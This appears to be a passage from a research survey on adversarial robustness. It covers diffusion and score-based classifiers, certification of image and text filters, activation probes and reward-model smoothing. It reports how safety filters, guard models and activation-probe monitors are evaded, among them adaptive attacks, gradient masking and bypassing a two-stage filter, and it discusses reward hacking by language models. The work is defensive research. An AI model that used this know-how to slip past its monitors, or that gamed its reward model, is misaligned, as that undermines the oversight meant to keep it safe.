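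The table gives results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network still classifies correctly after an attack. The attack here is AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In one column, the total length of the change to an image is at most 0.5, and in the other, each pixel value changes by at most 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, total length | Robust, per pixel |
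|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients towards class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients towards score difference | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, total-length limit | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, per-pixel limit | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Increasing λ, which puts more weight on alignment, steadily raised robust accuracy under the total-length limit, from 22.5% at λ = 0.1 to the 55.4% in the table at λ = 2. With a vision transformer, a different type of network, the score-based target reached 57.8% under the same limit, compared with 43.0% for adversarial training. Adding the alignment term to an existing form of adversarial training also raised robust accuracy, from 57.4% to 62.7% under the total-length limit and from 43.5% to 45.8% under the per-pixel limit.

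These are good reasons to think that training for alignment causes robustness, but weaker evidence that matching the score in particular does. Under the total-length limit, most of the gain could be had by pointing the gradients towards the class average, which doesn't require knowing the density, or towards a single arbitrary training image of the class (46.6%). All these targets change fairly smoothly between neighbouring images, so the benefit may come partly from removing small, rapid variations in the classifier's output. The score-based target did improve robustness further, especially under the per-pixel limit, where its robust accuracy was more than double that of the class-average target.

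If each logit's gradient equalled its score-based target in length as well as direction, the energy computed from the log-sum-exp would be the same for every image, so the network would still not have learned a density.

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodriguez-Munoz, Wang and Torralba use a simpler method, penalising the size of the input gradient on unmodified images without specifying its direction. They found this surprisingly effective, provided the network uses smooth activation functions, although researchers commonly thought it much inferior to adversarial training. Gradient penalties also tend to remove off-manifold sensitivity and produce aligned gradients, which suggests a rival explanation, that alignment and robustness could both be effects of a smoother classifier.

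Aligned gradients can also occur with very little robustness. The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence classifies several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from many layers of the network. Changes that raise its confidence in "cat" look like parts of a cat, and its developers offered this as evidence of robustness. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the per-pixel limit was 62% against AutoAttack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks adapted to the defence reduced this to 11%, and reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 48% to 14%.

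The defence had seemed robust because its random copies and its rule for combining predictions made the gradient a poor guide for an attacker. This is called gradient masking, and it makes a classifier hard to attack by standard methods even when small changes could still fool it. Zhang and colleagues overcame it using only known techniques. Their first attempt had a bug that allowed changes up to ten times too large, so the figures here come from the corrected version, which tested 100 images. They conclude that interpretable gradients are not a reliable sign of robustness. The networks that Ganz's team trained have no random component, so this form of masking is less of a worry for them, although a stronger attack could still lower their figures.

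### Classifiers built from diffusion models

A generative classifier models how probable an image is under each class and picks the class with the highest value. If knowing the score were enough for robustness, a good generative classifier should be robust. Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues tested this in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021), using a single network that had learned the class-conditional scores of CIFAR-10 at every noise level. They computed an image's density under a class by following a fixed path from the image to pure noise and adding up the changes in density along the way.

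The classifier was 95.0% accurate on clean images, close to the 95.4% of an ordinary network, and it also fitted the density well. But its robust accuracy was 0% under both the per-pixel and total-length limits. The test used only 216 images because computing one gradient took about 90 minutes, but the attack succeeded on all of them, so there is little doubt about the result.

Less extreme tests gave similar results. On images with common kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and compression, the score-based classifier was 76.2% accurate, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. When the noise-based types of damage were excluded, the ordinary network was ahead by 80.2% to 75.7%. So the score-based classifier's advantage was limited to random noise, which resembles what it had learned to remove.

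Zimmermann and colleagues ruled out one explanation for the failure, which is that the model represents the space between images poorly. Some earlier generative models showed signs of this problem by giving blends of two photographs a higher density than either photograph. This model correctly gave the blends a lower density but was still easy to fool. The researchers suggest instead that distance in pixel space matches human perception poorly for photographs, or that a robust generative classifier may need to compress images into far fewer dimensions.

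Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, got much better results by using a diffusion model differently. Their diffusion classifier adds noise to the image at many levels and uses the model to remove it, once for each possible label. A lower average error means a higher estimated density for that class, so the classifier picks the label with the lowest error. A second version, the Robust Diffusion Classifier, first adjusts the image by up to 8/255 per pixel value to make it more probable overall, then classifies the result. Neither version trains on attacked images.

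The table shows their results on 512 CIFAR-10 images. "Warping" is an attack that bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values independently. The adversarially trained networks also learned from images generated by a diffusion model.

| Classifier | Clean | Per pixel | Total length | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JEM | 92.9% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 0.05% |
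| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |
| Adversarial, per-pixel limit | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |
| Adversarial, total-length limit | 95.9% | 53.3% | 84.8% | 5.1% |

The adversarially trained networks almost completely failed against warping attacks, which they had not been trained on, while the diffusion classifiers held up. The size of the difference is uncertain because warping did not lower the plain diffusion classifier's accuracy at all, which may mean the attack was badly suited to it.

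Chen and colleagues also report that an ideal diffusion classifier would be 100% robust. Their ideal model has the lowest possible error on the training and test images together, so it compares each attacked image with a stored collection that includes the correctly labelled original. A real classifier has to recognise images it has never seen, so the result is less encouraging than it sounds.

The score-based classifier and the diffusion classifier both use the scores of each class, so the scores alone can't explain why only one of them fails completely. The score-based classifier follows one fixed path, while the diffusion classifier averages its denoising errors over random noise. A follow-up paper by the same group, *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024), proves that this averaging limits how fast the classifier's output can change with the image. The proof assumes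 that the denoiser's output stays in the normal range of pixel values, but not that the denoiser works well. So this part of the robustness comes from smoothing, much as in the theorem of Cohen's team.

The bound explains only part of the measured robustness. It certifies an average radius of 0.156 and can never exceed 0.39, yet the diffusion classifier withstood the tested attacks of length 0.5 on 77% of images. To get larger certificates, the group extended the classifier to noisy images and applied ordinary randomized smoothing. On CIFAR-10, it certified correct verdicts for 82.2% of images at a radius of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. The previous best method, which also used diffusion, was four to six percentage points lower. Here the score does contribute to the guarantee, because a good model of noisy images gives a larger majority in the vote.

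### Later tests of diffusion-based defences

Unlike a certificate, robust accuracy measured under attack can fall when someone finds a better attack. This happened to DiffPure, a defence that cleans an image with a diffusion model before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Its developers reported 71.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the per-pixel limit. A later evaluation lowered this to 51.1%, and *ADBM* (2024) lowered it again to 45.8% by using more exact gradients and more averaging over the defence's randomness. Chen's team independently got 44.5%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in such tests.

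Chen's team found that attacks on DiffPure work because some of the perturbation remains after the diffusion model cleans the image, and the ordinary classifier then mislabels the cleaned image. The attacks do not make the diffusion model produce an image of another class. This is a reason to let the diffusion model classify the image itself, as the team's method does.

The 75.7% for the Robust Diffusion Classifier comes from its developers' own tests. The full method adjusts the image in five steps, and an exact attack on it needs too much memory, so they used an approximate gradient. They could compare exact and approximate attacks only on a version with one adjustment step, where robust accuracy was nearly equal (69.5% and 69.9%). They also found that the classifier's gradients varied far less from run to run than DiffPure's, so randomness is unlikely to be hiding the gradient. The result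 is more credible than DiffPure's original figure, but it is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Adversarial training has improved greatly since 2018, but the best networks still fail often. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. When an attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, the most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 75.3% of images correctly, compared with 93.6% of clean images. The Robust Diffusion Classifier's 75.7% is practically the same, since it was measured on 512 images and has a standard error of about two percentage points.

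On ImageNet, the 30 listed models average 73.1% accuracy on clean images and 46.7% under attack, with a limit half as large (4/255). The newest entries in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024, so the figures may not include the most recent methods.

Robust models are also less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared them with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, under the per-pixel limit, and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 comparison is approximate because more than half of the models had no exact counterpart. For the 41 that did, the loss was 7.9 points. This matters for a safety filter because most uploads are not attacks, and a filter that is less accurate on clean images blocks more harmless ones or misses more harmful ones.

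### Image safety filters under attack

CIFAR-10 classifiers sort small pictures into categories such as ships and frogs, whereas safety filters have to recognise content that people may disagree about. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested eight filters on about 10,000 images that they had labelled as safe or unsafe, in 11 categories including violence, hate and sexual content. Some images came from the web and others from image generators. Five of the filters were conventional classifiers. The other three, including OpenAI's GPT-4V, were general vision-language models, which take an image and a text instruction as input.

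The vision-language models were vulnerable to attackers with full access, but they withstood perturbations better than the conventional classifiers. Filters trained from scratch on labelled images, such as the nudity detector NudeNet, were the weakest. Three of the other conventional classifiers add a small trained component to CLIP, a network already trained on a large collection of images and captions. Broad pretraining therefore seems to help, though these filters also differ in architecture and training data.

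Most of the filters were easier to fool on AI-generated images than on real ones. Perturbations of the same size lowered their confidence and increased their loss more on the AI-generated images. Qu and colleagues attribute this to differences in style, layout and image quality, such as artistic depictions and grids of pictures. They then adapted LLaVA, an open vision-language model, with training examples that included many AI-generated images. The resulting filter, PerspectiveVision, was significantly more robust to several attacks on both kinds of image.

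Qu's team lists no training method for the conventional filters that involves noise or adversarial images, so the benchmark does not test whether robust training helps. Its results do suggest that unfamiliar inputs and adversarial perturbations worsen each other's effects. Robustness certificates based on real photographs may therefore be weak evidence of robustness on generated ones. The benchmark also predates filters such as ShieldGemma 2 and Shieldstral, so its ranking may not apply to them.

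The filters make many mistakes even without an attack. Their average F1 score, which accounts for both missed unsafe images and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect filter, was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. The people who labelled the images agreed only moderately (0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so the labels are partly a matter of judgement.

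### Why a certificate is not a security guarantee

A certificate shows that small changes to an image would not change the label the classifier gives it, but that label may still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this makes certificates misleading as a security measure, since an image that an attacker has already altered can also receive one.

Suppose a harmful image lies 0.6 from a filter's boundary, and an attacker moves it 1.2 straight across, so that it lies 0.6 inside the harmless region. Smoothing may certify the altered image as "harmless" with a radius of up to 0.6, the same maximum as for the original image's verdict. The operator sees only the altered image and can't tell from the certificate that anything is wrong.

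Cullen and colleagues warn that operators who take the word "guarantee" at face value may neglect other protections, and they call the result closer to "security theater" than security. Limits on the length of a change also do not cover many rotations and other geometric changes. Certificates can even help attackers by showing them where no successful change exists, so they can search elsewhere. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

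This criticism applies to certificates for individual uploads, whose correct labels are unknown. It is weaker against certified accuracy on a labelled test set, which counts only correct verdicts. Cohen's team certified 49% of ImageNet test photographs at a radius of 0.5. This means that, except for a small chance of statistical error, no attack within that radius could change the smoothed classifier's correct verdict on those photographs. Operators can use certified accuracy to compare filters if real uploads resemble the test images and attackers make only small changes.

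### The dispute over what robust training achieves

Researchers also disagree about whether robust training teaches networks the concepts that people intend. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Davis sees adversarial training as a hopeful sign. The "squiggles" are irregularities in a network's category boundaries that let tiny changes to an input alter its classification. If training can smooth them until the boundaries match the ones people use, adversarial examples are a fault of current methods, not of neural networks in general.

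Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained ImageNet classifiers to withstand image changes with a total length of up to 10, then searched for changes of up to 30 that altered how the networks classified the images. For comparison, two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. When people saw the images for less than a second, these changes also altered what they reported seeing, while random changes of length 30 did not. The robust networks had apparently become sensitive to some of the same features as people.

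Critics reply that adversarial training teaches a network to rely less on particular features without teaching it the intended concept. The method also requires a definition of what the attacker may do and correct labels for the altered inputs. With photographs, developers can assume that a tiny change leaves the label the same. They have no equally obvious rule for a model that judges whether an AI system's plan is good, especially if the system searches through unusual plans for one that the model will approve.

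The results on warping support the critics. A network that had learned what a horse looks like should still recognise one in a slightly bent picture, yet robust accuracy fell from 70.9% under the per-pixel limit to 2.9% under warping. The same network withstood changes under the total-length limit on 69.7% of images, so robust training does teach more than resistance to one exact attack, but both limits concern small changes to pixel values. Most of the images that Salvatore's team generated from random pixels looked like noise even when the network was robust, which is further evidence against a close match with human concepts.

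## How far the theory carries to text filters and activation probes

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, whose inputs can change by arbitrarily small amounts. A text filter receives a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies a hundredth of the way from "bank" to "bark". So nobody can add Gaussian noise to a sentence, and the filter's logit has no gradient with respect to the text. Activation probes take lists of real numbers as input, so the theory applies to them unchanged, although it guarantees little about a simple probe.

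### Edits in place of gradients

Bayes' rule holds for text as well as for images. For a text x, the ideal logit is

logit(x) = log p(x | harmful) − log p(x | harmless) + constant,

where p is now an ordinary probability and the constant depends only on how common each class is. Suppose that someone edits x into another text, x′. Writing the same equation for x′ and subtracting removes the constant:

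logit(x′) − logit(x) = log [p(x′ | harmful) / p(x | harmful)] − log [p(x′ | harmless) / p(x | harmless)].

This is the discrete counterpart of the difference of scores. A score gives the change in log density for a tiny step, while each term on the right gives the change in log probability for a whole edit, which can be one word or a complete rewrite.

If an edit makes a text 20 times as common among harmful texts and 4 times as common among harmless ones, the logit rises by log 5, or 1.6, which takes a probability of harm from 50% to 83%. An edit that made the text 5 times as common among harmful texts, and equally common among harmless ones as before, would have the same effect. As with images, the filter's output doesn't reflect changes in frequency that both classes share. A typing error makes a text rarer in both classes, usually by a similar factor, so the ideal logit hardly changes.

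Language models make it possible to calculate both terms, because they build up the probability of a text one token at a time. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, use this formula for a text of n tokens and a class c:

log p(x | c) = Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens, c), for i = 1 to n.

The ideal logit is therefore a constant plus one term per token, and each term compares how predictable that token is in harmful and in harmless text. In "how do I kill a Python process", the term for "kill" may well be positive, but the terms for "Python" and "process" lower the sum. Replacing one word changes its own term and the terms of all later tokens, since those depend on the tokens before them.

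The identity holds only for an ideal filter, and only on texts that can occur in both classes. Most token strings occur in neither class, so the training loss does not constrain the filter's output on them. Adding Gaussian noise solves the equivalent problem for images, but text needs a different kind of noise.

### Noise made of missing words

Researchers mostly damage text in three ways. Masking replaces randomly chosen words with a placeholder, deletion removes them and closes the gap, and substitution swaps them for other words, such as synonyms. A filter trained on damaged texts learns the posterior for those texts, so the identity applies to their probabilities.

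Masking leads to a particularly neat result. Suppose that the noise hides each word independently with probability m. Take a damaged text with a blank in it, and compare it with the same text after a word w has filled that blank. Within class c, the filled version is more or less common than the blank one by the factor

[(1 − m) / m] × P(w | visible words, c).

The first part arises because the noise had to spare the word instead of hiding it, and the second because the word had to be w. The first part is the same for both classes and cancels, so the change in the ideal logit is

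log P(w | visible words, harmful) − log P(w | visible words, harmless).

Each term is the output of a model that fills in blanks, the closest text equivalent of a denoiser. A masked-text filter's response to a word is therefore the difference between two such models' outputs, just as an image classifier's gradient is the difference between two denoisers' outputs. If a phishing filter is given "your account has been" followed by a blank, and "suspended" fills that blank 30% of the time in phishing emails and 3% of the time in ordinary ones, the word raises the logit by log 10, or 2.3. This change gives the ratio of 10 but neither percentage. Deletion has no equally simple formula, because it doesn't mark where the missing words were.

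Gradients can also be recovered by working with embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model first turns its tokens. We can add Gaussian noise to these numbers or differentiate with respect to them, and the continuous identity then holds for the noisy embeddings. But real tokens are isolated points in this space, so the ideal slope can grow without limit as the noise shrinks, as it did in the example with one point per class. A small region around a text's embeddings also contains no other text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that certificates for such regions typically fail to cover even one edit to the text.

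### What text certificates cover

*AdaptDel* applies randomized smoothing to text, using thousands of copies with words randomly deleted instead of copies with noise added. The certificate guarantees that the verdict will not change if up to a given number of words are inserted, deleted or replaced.

The proof works because two similar texts often turn into the same fragment. If the noise deletes each word with probability 0.9 and an attacker has replaced r words, the noise deletes all the replaced words with probability 0.9^r, and the attacker's changes then make no difference. The winning label can therefore lose at most 1 − 0.9^r of the votes. A unanimous verdict survives six replacements, because the label keeps at least 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the votes, but a seventh could overturn it. If the noise deletes 95% of words, the limit is 13 replacements.

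Earlier methods used the same deletion rate for every text. Huang and colleagues raise it for long texts, which usually still make sense after losing a larger share of their words. In their spam experiment, a minimum rate of 90% leaves about 23 words of any email of average length or longer. The table shows the effects of different minimum rates. The last column gives the average number of certified edits, counting misclassified texts as zero.

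| Task | Minimum deletion rate | Accuracy | Certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 50% | 98.2% | 0.5 |
| Spam emails | 90% | 97.7% | 6.3 |
| Spam emails | 95% | 97.7% | 11.6 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 50% | 94.6% | 0.3 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 90% | 88.0% | 2.9 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 95% | 85.3% | 4.3 |
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 50% | 67.9% | 0.2 |
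| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 90% | 57.0% | 1.0 |
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 95% | 48.4% | 1.4 |

A dozen words are enough to recognise spam but not to tell a three-star review from a four-star one. Safety filters probably have to handle both kinds of case. Some harmful requests contain words that show they are harmful, while others differ from harmless ones only in purpose or context, which heavy deletion would destroy. *AdaptDel* does not test harmful prompts.

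Huang's team also ran five published attacks on 200 texts from each of three datasets. On film reviews, the most damaging attack cut the smoothed classifier's accuracy to 48.5%. The lowest accuracy for a classifier with adversarial training was 6%, although it did better than the smoothed classifier against two of the five attacks. On spam, the lowest accuracy was 93.5% for the smoothed classifier and 51% for the adversarially trained one. The researchers counted an attack as a failure if it had not succeeded within 3,000 queries or two hours, so an attacker who kept going longer might do better. Certifying a single text took roughly two to four seconds, which is slow for a filter that has to screen every message.

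The average spam email in these data has 228 words, so a certificate for six edits covers changes to less than 3% of it. Paraphrasing or translating a request changes nearly every word, so the result is far outside the certificate. Inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a text, but it is only one edit, so the certificate can still cover it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits is only a stand-in for judging whether two texts mean the same thing.

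*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep the meaning intact by replacing words with synonyms instead of deleting them. A language model first cuts the text down to its most informative words. The method then makes 1,000 altered copies, groups them by meaning, and counts votes only within the largest group. With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average certificate covered 1.6 replaced words for sentences from film reviews and 3.5 for news articles.

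These certificates cover only word replacements in the shortened text. An attacker edits the original text, and those edits could change which words the language model keeps. The proof also treats the substitute for a hidden word as depending only on the visible words, but a synonym depends on the hidden word itself. The averages may therefore overstate what Wang and colleagues can guarantee.

### A probe with two features

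Gaussian noise is easy to add to an activation probe's inputs, and an example with two activations can be worked out by hand. Suppose harmful and harmless cases are equally common, and the two activations are independent and Gaussian within each class. The first activation has class means 2 apart and a variance of 4. The second has class means only 0.2 apart and a variance of 0.01, so its signal is small but reliable. The ideal weight on each activation is the gap between its class means divided by its variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 20.

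Adding noise of variance 1 raises the variances to 5 and 1.01, so the ideal weights become 2/5 = 0.4 and 0.2/1.01, or about 0.2. The second activation, which previously dominated the verdict, now barely affects it because the noise is far larger than the gap between the activation's two class means.

| | Ordinary probe | Noise-trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.5 and 20 | 0.4 and 0.2 |
| Accuracy on clean activations | 87% | 70% |
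| Accuracy on noisy activations | 55% | 68% |
| Shift that moves an average harmful case to the boundary | 0.125 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy if an attacker shifts every case by 0.3 | 6% | 64% |

The shift is the logit of an average harmful case divided by the length of the weight vector. This is 2.5/20.0, or 0.125, for the ordinary probe and 0.42/0.45, or 0.94, for the noise-trained one. The noise-trained probe is thus about seven and a half times as hard to move, but it loses 17 percentage points of accuracy. For attacks shorter than about 0.07, the ordinary probe is still more accurate.

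Each probe's weights are an exact difference of scores, for clean activations in the first probe and noisy activations in the second. The second probe is more robust because it ignores a faint feature that an attacker could easily overwrite, but ignoring that feature also makes it less accurate. It does not contain more information about the data than the first.

The result also depends on how the activations are scaled. Developers often standardise activations, dividing each by its standard deviation. The gaps are then 1 and 2, both variances are 1, and noise of variance 1 doubles both variances. Training with this noise halves both weights, which makes the probe less confident without changing any verdict. Activations don't share a natural scale as pixels do, so the developer has to choose what counts as noise of the same size in every direction. If activations are correlated, standardising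 them one by one does not fully remove the effect.

Randomized smoothing adds nothing to a linear probe. The probe's boundary is flat, so a vote over noisy copies classifies each input the same way as the probe, and the certified radius is just the distance to the boundary, which one can calculate directly. That distance is measured in activation space, and replacing a single word in the prompt may move the activations much further.

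As the noise grows, its variance far exceeds the original variances, and the weights become proportional to the differences between the class means. Some developers build such probes directly, by subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) fits probes both in this way and by logistic regression, the usual method of training a linear classifier with cross-entropy. Training with heavy noise moves the logistic regression probe towards the one built from averages.

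### Probes in practice

Anthropic trained its early probes without noise, so their results are better evidence about design than about robust training. Cunningham and colleagues tested the probes on about 6,500 harmful prompts, including some disguised in ways absent from the training data and some that people had used successfully against a model with other defences. They judged each classifier by how many harmful prompts it caught while flagging 0.1% to 10% of harmless ones.

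The simplest probe averaged the activations over the whole prompt and did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because a short dangerous passage in a long prompt barely changes the average. A probe that used the highest value of a running average over the tokens did much better, performing between separate classifiers that need 2% and 9% of the main model's computation. Retraining only the main model's final layer did better still, slightly beating a classifier that needs 25% of that computation.

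The models with retrained final layers had a clearly higher loss on held-out examples like the training data than fully trained models that did equally well on the test prompts. How close a classifier is to the ideal posterior for synthetic training prompts is thus a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar prompts. This matters for the theory because the identity describes the ideal classifier for the training distribution.

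The study didn't test direct attacks on the probes, since the people who wrote the attack prompts had no access to the probes and didn't know about them. Cunningham's team warns that probes might do worse than separate classifiers against direct attacks, partly because probes are built into the model under attack. In a two-stage system like Anthropic's later one, an attacker who reliably gets past the probe never faces the stronger second stage.

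In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a filter to detect toxic comments from a language model's embedding of the whole text. The filter was a logistic regression on the last token's activations, scaled to length 1. They then disturbed the activations to simulate an update to the language model, leaving the filter unchanged. The chance that the filter ranked a random toxic comment above a random harmless one fell from between 85% and 90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The filter's average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and the filter was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors.

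The disturbance Sahoo's team used turns an activation list by about 31 degrees, though the team describes it as about one degree. Noise of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates has a typical length of 0.6 (0.02 times the square root of 896), and it is added to a list of length 1. A large effect is then less surprising, especially for a filter that, like the two-feature probe, gives large weights to activations that vary little.

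In another test, the team shifted all the activation lists by the same short vector. This adds nearly the same amount to every logit, so it should leave the ranking of comments almost unchanged. Yet the ranking again fell to about chance, which suggests an error in the experiment or in its description. The paper also concludes that training a model to follow instructions makes toxic text harder to separate from harmless text, but it compared an untuned model of 0.6 billion parameters with a tuned one of 4 billion, so size could explain the difference.

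Sahoo and colleagues simulated the drift, and they caution that real updates may behave differently. Their advice to retest a filter trained on a model's activations with fresh labelled data after each update is still sensible, because the filter's confidence may not drop when it stops working. They did not test whether training on noise would have helped.

### Modelling each class of text

If a filter is weak because it learns only a ratio, one remedy is to learn the probabilities themselves. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained a small language model on online comments, each preceded by a special token for "toxic" or "not toxic". To classify a new comment, they calculated its probability after each token and chose the label that made the comment more probable. This classifier explicitly contains both terms of the discrete identity.

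They tested it on groups of comments in which relying on a misleading cue would give the wrong label. In the training data, for example, mentions of certain demographic groups correlate with toxicity, so an ordinary classifier may learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. The table gives each model's accuracy on ordinary test comments and on the group where it did worst. All three models have the same architecture and size.

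| What the model learned | Ordinary comments | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Label given text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Label given text, and text overall | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Text given label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The model in the middle row is directly relevant to the theory because it learned the overall probability of text, which a classifier normally lacks, as well as the posterior. By Bayes' rule, together they determine the probability of text within each class. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, all three models would give the same verdicts. In practice, adding the overall probability made no difference, while modelling each class separately helped a great deal.

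Li and colleagues attribute this to how the models learn from easy examples. Once an ordinary classifier gets these right by relying on the misleading cue, they soon contribute little to the training gradient, so training does little to move the classifier toward better evidence. A model that has to predict every word keeps learning from the easy examples.

The generative classifier had a smaller advantage over better-tuned ordinary classifiers. The standard one reached 53.3% on its worst group, and one trained on balanced classes reached 58.1%. On ordinary comments, the generative classifier made about twice as many mistakes as the standard one, which would be a serious problem for a busy filter. In simulations with normally distributed data, the generative approach did better when the genuine evidence varied little within each class and worse when it varied a lot. All these tests used natural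 shifts in the data, so they do not show how well such a classifier would withstand an attacker.

### Adversarial training, model size and unseen prompts

Adversarial training also works for text, using edited texts instead of altered images. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, studied how the effect of adversarial training depends on model size. The researchers turned language models of different sizes into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection, then ran an automated attack that added ten tokens to each text. Without adversarial training, larger models tended to be more robust, but chance differences between training runs could outweigh the effect of doubling a model's size, and sometimes even that of a tenfold increase.

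The trend was much clearer with adversarial training, where larger models learned faster and ended up more robust. In each round, the researchers added 200 attacked examples to a training set that began with 2,000 clean ones. After ten rounds on film reviews, an attack that ran three times as long as the one used in training still succeeded about half the time against small models, but less than 20% of the time against large ones. Training against a much weaker kind of attack also gave some protection against a stronger one, but only in the larger models. The largest models in the adversarial training tests had about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. FAR.AI planned to study separate moderation classifiers next, an approach it associated with 2022 work by Ziegler and colleagues.

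Resisting a known type of attack is easier than handling new kinds of prompt. Young (2025) tested ten guard models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, and all ten did worse on newly written prompts than on public ones. The model with the highest overall accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones.

### Smoothing ideas for reward models

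A reward model rates a language model's replies during training, and the language model learns to produce replies that get high ratings. It may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so that ratings rise while quality falls. This problem, called reward hacking, resembles an attack on a classifier, with the language model as the attacker.

Reward models normally learn from pairs of replies to the same prompt. The difference between the model's ratings of the two replies is the log odds that a person prefers the first. As with a classifier's logits, only differences affect the loss, so even an ideal reward model doesn't estimate how common a prompt or reply is.

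Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, borrow the idea of a certified radius but apply it to the reward model's weights instead of its input. During training, the language model writes several replies to a prompt. Those rated above the group's average become more likely, and the others less likely. The researchers ask how far the reward model's final-layer weights would have to move before a reply changed sides. If A is the reply's rating minus the group average, h is the list of features that the final layer receives for that reply, and h̄ is the average list for the group, the answer is

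radius = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The formula for a linear probe's distance to its boundary is similar, but for a probe the weights stay fixed and the activations move. Ono's team multiplies each reply's effect on training by 1 − ε/radius, where ε sets how cautious the method is. Suppose two replies both have A = 0.5, but their features lie 2 and 10 from the group average, giving radii of 0.25 and 0.05. With ε = 0.04, the first reply keeps 84% of its effect and the second keeps 20%. If the radius is smaller than ε, the effect changes sign.

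A larger reward model scored the outputs against human-written references. With the method, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained to summarise posts won 60% of comparisons, compared with 21% after standard training and 47% with the next best method. The method came first in five of six settings. In the sixth, it won 66%, about the same as standard training, while another method won 78%. It also did not prevent collapse when the usual penalty for drifting from the original language model was very weak.

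The radius is exact only if the features stay fixed and only the final layer changes, so it guarantees nothing about changes to the text. But robustness to changes in the final layer and robustness to changes in the input seem to be related. When Ono and colleagues added noise to the reward model's input embeddings, replies with a larger radius stayed on the same side of the average more often, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would be a perfect match). The method uses neither a density nor a score, so its success is not evidence that reward models have learned either one.

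### A score for activations

By the identity, a probe lacks the overall score of the activations, and researchers have now trained a model that supplies it. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on a billion activation lists, each taken from a middle layer of a Llama model as it read web text. The diffusion model receives a mixture of real activations and noise,

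z = (1 − t) × activations + t × noise,

and predicts the noise minus the activations. Subtracting t times this prediction from z gives an estimate of the clean activations, and Tweedie's formula, adjusted for the factor 1 − t, turns the estimate into a score.

The diffusion model matches the distribution of real activations well but not perfectly. For the smaller Llama model, the distance between generated and real activations was 0.53, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real activations, on the same kind of measure as the FID for images. For the larger one, the distances were 5.93 and 2.60. Luo's team also mixed real activations half and half with noise, restored them with the diffusion model, and put them back into the larger language model. This raised the language model's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder, a common tool that rebuilds activations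 from a small number of learned features.

The main use so far is steering, adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its replies more positive. A large vector produces activations that the model would never compute by itself, and the text becomes repetitive or garbled. Adding noise and then denoising moves the activations back towards realistic ones while keeping most of the intended effect. At the same strength of effect, the text was more fluent than without this step. A linear probe could not do this alone, because its gradient is the same everywhere.

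Luo and colleagues did not use their diffusion model for monitoring, and it does not distinguish harmful from harmless text. In principle, combining it with a probe trained on noisy activations, as in classifier guidance, would give the score of harmful activations alone. Both models would need the same layer, noise level and mix of texts, so a diffusion model trained on web pages would not match a probe trained on synthetic prompts.

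None of these studies compared a text monitor's gradient with a score, so they leave open whether the identity describes real text filters and probes well, or only ideal ones. Comparing a probe with the overall score would be a weak test, because the overall score cancels from the logit's gradient. A proper test would train one diffusion model on activations from harmful texts and another on activations from harmless texts, then check whether the difference between their scores matches the probe's gradient in direction and length. For a text filter, the equivalent test would edit many texts and compare each change in the logit with the change predicted by two language models, one for each class. The comment classifier that Li's team built already provides such a pair for toxicity.

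## Whether robust classifiers are easier to invert

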